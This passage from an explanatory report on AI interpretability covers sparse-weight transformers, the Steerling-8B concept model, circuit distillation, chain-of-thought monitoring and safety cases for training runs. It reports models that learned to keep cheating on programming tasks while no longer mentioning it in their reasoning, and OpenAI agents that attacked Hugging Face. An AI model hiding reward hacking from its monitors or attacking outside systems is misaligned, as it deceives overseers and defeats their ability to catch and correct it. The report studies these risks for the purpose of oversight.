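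In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model generate up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short program, and tested the best rule on new text.

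Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss back to within 0.0001 of normal, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover little, say 15%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 15%, so 85%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
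|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, which leaves about 200 nonzero weights in every 10,000. Of these, 19 have a reliable rule and 181 don't. The dense model has more weights with a reliable rule, about 150 in every 10,000, but it also has 9,850 without one. Most of the gain in readability comes from having fewer weights to explain. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

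### Language models built around named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* makes a model pass information through human-named concepts before it answers. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that this idea is established in image recognition but has only recently entered the core design of language models. The largest example with published details is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026.

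Steerling has a component between its last layer and its output that represents over 33,000 named concepts, plus unnamed features for anything those concepts don't cover. The score of each possible next token is the exact sum of the contributions from these concepts and features. For the word "euros", "money" might contribute 2.1, "shopping" 0.6 and the unnamed features 0.8, for a total of 3.5. Switching "money" off would lower the score to 1.4.

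*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' own paper, reports that Steerling's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It also describes the penalty for using the concepts as small and fixed regardless of model size. If this holds for larger models, the trade-off is much better than with weight sparsity. But Guide Labs designed both the model and most of the measures of its interpretability, and several of those measures test what the model was trained to do, such as predict the concepts accurately.

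The design also explains only the last step of the model's computation. The concept component makes up about 4% of the weights, and the transformer beneath it is as hard to read as any other. If Steerling answered Mara's question, its concepts might show that the answer concerned money and subtraction, but not how the model arrived at 8.

The names also come from another model. Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into a list of concepts and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text. If the annotator consistently confused prices with discounts, Steerling could learn a concept called "price" that also stands for discounts, and its explanations would then include the earlier model's mistake.

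A participant in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* raised the related objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts didn't influence its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this, since changing a concept changes the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept matches its label.

In a separate test, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compares Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, with Steerling, whose concept values the experimenters could replace with their own. The paper concludes that mechanistic methods can't correct language models' errors, even when internal representations are nearly perfect. This counts against Guide Labs' claim that users can diagnose a bad output and fix it by adjusting concepts, though a model can be readable without being easy to correct.

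### Passing a known circuit to the student

Sparse weights and named concepts make a single model easier to read, but they don't ensure that what people know about its predecessor still applies to it. Ordinary distillation can move or destroy a circuit, as it did in DistilGPT-2. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried to prevent this by training the student to match selected parts of the teacher as well as the teacher's answers.

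Their teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and the students had 1 and 3 billion. One task was to keep track of objects in boxes. For example, a text puts a phone in Box A and some keys in Box C, and the model then has to name what Box C holds. Other researchers had already found the attention heads that do this. The method has three steps:

1. Disable each relevant head in both models, one at a time, and measure the accuracy that remains.
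2. Pair each student head with the teacher head whose removal leaves the most similar accuracy.
3. Train the student's heads to give the right answers and to respond to prompts in the same way as their partners.

The third step needs a way to compare heads of different sizes. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, looks at which prompts a head treats as similar. If two heads both respond alike to all prompts about Box C and differently to the rest, their CKA is close to 1, whatever their individual activations are. The training then reduces

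loss = error in the answers + λ × Σ (1 − CKA),

where the sum covers all the pairs and λ sets how much they count.

On the box task, the 3-billion-weight student began at 72% accuracy. Training all its weights on answers alone raised this to 78%, and circuit distillation raised it to 82%, close to the teacher's 85%. When the researchers paired the heads at random, accuracy fell to 63%, so the pairing matters. The gain was smaller on a second task, which asks what a character in a story believes. Circuit distillation reached 65% on that task, compared with 63% for training on answers alone.

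The researchers compared the smaller student's attention heads with the teacher's on new box questions, because higher accuracy doesn't show that the student has acquired the teacher's mechanism.

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | Circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Rank correlation between the importance of paired heads | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
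| Attention that three key student heads give to the right object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Share of the student's 20 most important heads that are in its own circuit | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The 90% figure in the last row comes from comparing the student only with its own circuit, so it doesn't measure overlap with the teacher. It was also higher before any training. The first two rows measure transfer, and they show a large but incomplete improvement.

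The pairing is also rough. Suppose removing one of the student's heads lowers its accuracy from 72% to 66%, and removing one of the teacher's heads lowers the teacher's from 85% to 66%. The method pairs these heads because both models end up at 66%, even though the teacher lost about three times as much accuracy and its head may do a different job. Wadhwa and colleagues call this part of the method heuristic.

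If the transfer became reliable, researchers could reuse an explanation of one generation in the next. They would know which heads to check in the student and what those heads should do, so they could test an existing explanation instead of searching for a new one. But someone must first find the circuit in the teacher, the developers need access to the teacher's internals, and the student must already be able to do the task a little. A mechanism that nobody has noticed would not be transferred this way, so the student may lose it, rearrange it or inherit it undetected, as in ordinary distillation.

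### Leaving the written reasoning alone

A chain of thought is readable without any special architecture, and the main way to keep it informative is to avoid rewarding or punishing what it contains. Suppose a model gets 1 point for answering Mara's question correctly but loses half a point if its reasoning mentions copying from the teacher's note. If it does the sum, it is right 80% of the time and averages 0.8 points. If it copies, it gets 0.5 points when it says so and 1 point when it doesn't. Training therefore favours hidden copying, even though the penalty was meant to stop the copying.

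Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported this effect in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Drori and colleagues found that same year that grading only the final output doesn't fully protect the reasoning. A model that learns to write acceptable answers may also start to write acceptable-looking reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Rewarding a harmless-looking answer also reinforces the reasoning that usually comes before it, since the answer follows from that reasoning.

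Under this practice, a developer who reads a plan to cheat in the chain of thought can't simply train the model not to write such plans. The developer has to catch the cheating in the model's actions or remove the reason for it. A ban on judging the content of the chain of thought still allows penalties for length, which make a model cheaper to run but leave less to read. Short chains of thought are generally harder to monitor.

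Developers can also break the rule by accident. According to a second-hand summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some training runs had based rewards partly on the chain of thought, against company policy. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI reportedly found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, fixed the error and asked Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR to review its analysis.

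In recursive development, such an accident may also affect later models. A successor trained on the reasoning of a model that learned to leave things out may learn to do the same, even if nobody ever grades the successor's own reasoning.

### What developers could report

Redwood Research has proposed that companies share how far their architectures allow reasoning and communication that people can't read. The key number would be the greatest opaque serial depth a model reaches in practice. Redwood would also find it useful to know how depth varies in use and how far the company could raise it without losing performance. Companies can calculate a design's depth before training, while they can still choose another. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text, but outsiders can't check this.

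A depth figure doesn't identify a model's ancestors, although Redwood also wants companies to flag distillation from deep models. A fuller record would list every model that supplied training data, grades or code, with its exact version and how much it contributed. If researchers then found a hidden preference in one model, developers could look up which later models had learned from it. Compiling this record could be a lot of work. If each model had three direct ancestors, with no overlap, five generations would include 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 models.

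Such a record would show which models a trait could have come from, but not whether it was passed on, because people can't detect a trait such as a love of owls by reading a list of numbers. It also wouldn't explain why the developers chose those models.

### Justifying a training run in advance

In other industries, developers of dangerous systems write a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For AI, a safety case made at deployment may come too late, because a model can cause harm during training or testing and may have helped to build its successor before its release.

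A safety case for a training run would have to rely on evidence that exists before the model does. This evidence could include the model's planned depth, how its rewards are calculated, the record of its ancestors and the behaviour of smaller models trained the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest that sparse models of narrow behaviours could also contribute to safety cases.

OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to the company, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra and paused many tasks until they met the new standard. These rules mainly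 cover containing a model and watching what it does, so a training run could satisfy all of them and still produce a model that nobody can read.

Formal commitments mostly concern finished products. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers the company's released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, to address the risk that they get around human oversight. A model used only to write training data for its successor could therefore receive less scrutiny than the released successor.

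### Who has adopted what

No leading company appears to have built its main model with sparse weights, named concepts or circuit distillation.

| Practice | Adoption so far | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Small research models | Nearly everything, because OpenAI published the weights, circuits and code |
| Named concepts | Steerling-8B | What happens when someone changes a concept, but not easily whether its label is right |
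| Circuit distillation | Academic experiments with Llama 3 | The main results, for anyone who repeats the training on the open models |
| Not grading the chain of thought | A policy at OpenAI | Very little without access to the training code |
| Reporting depth | For Astra, only a rough comparison with GPT-4 | The depth of open models, but not of closed ones |
| Recording a model's ancestors | No full public record for a leading model | Only what a company chooses to disclose |
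| Evidence before a training run | OpenAI, for one large run in August 2026 | Only the company's own account |

Depth is the easiest of these to check with access. Redwood believes that existing AI models can estimate it well once they have the details of the design. Checking that nobody graded the chain of thought is much harder, because an auditor would have to trace every way its text could affect a reward. OpenAI's own staff missed some of these in several models.
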